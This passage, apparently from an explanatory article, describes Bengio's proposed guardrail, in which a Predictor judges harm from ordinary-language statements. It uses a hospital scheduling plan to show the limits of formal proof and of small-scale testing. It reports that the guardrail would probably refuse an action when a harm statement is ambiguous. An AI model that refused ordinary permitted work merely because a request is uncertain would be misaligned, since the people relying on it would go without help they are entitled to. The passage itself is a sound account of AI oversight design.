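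Those two conditions fully describe sorting a list, but nobody can describe a good hospital plan as completely. A computer can check that the plan stays within budget and that the rota gives every nurse enough rest. If someone thinks to add the rule, it can also check that patients leave the waiting list only after surgery or at their own request. It can't prove that patients will read their messages or that surgeons will agree to a new timetable, because these are predictions about people.

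"Harm" is just as hard to define. Bengio thinks it is essentially impossible to write a formula for deciding whether an event is harmful when people and society are involved, so he wants the Predictor to work with statements in ordinary language. If a statement about harm has several reasonable meanings, he expects the Predictor to be less certain, and the guardrail would then probably refuse the action.

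When proof is impossible, people can sometimes run a test. Scientists who can't follow a tool's reasoning about a protein can still make the protein in a laboratory and see whether it folds as predicted. The hospital could send the text message to 100 patients, remove nobody, and phone those who didn't reply to find out how many still wanted their operations. But a test involves carrying out part of the plan, and some plans, such as closing a hospital's only emergency department, can't be tried on a small scale.
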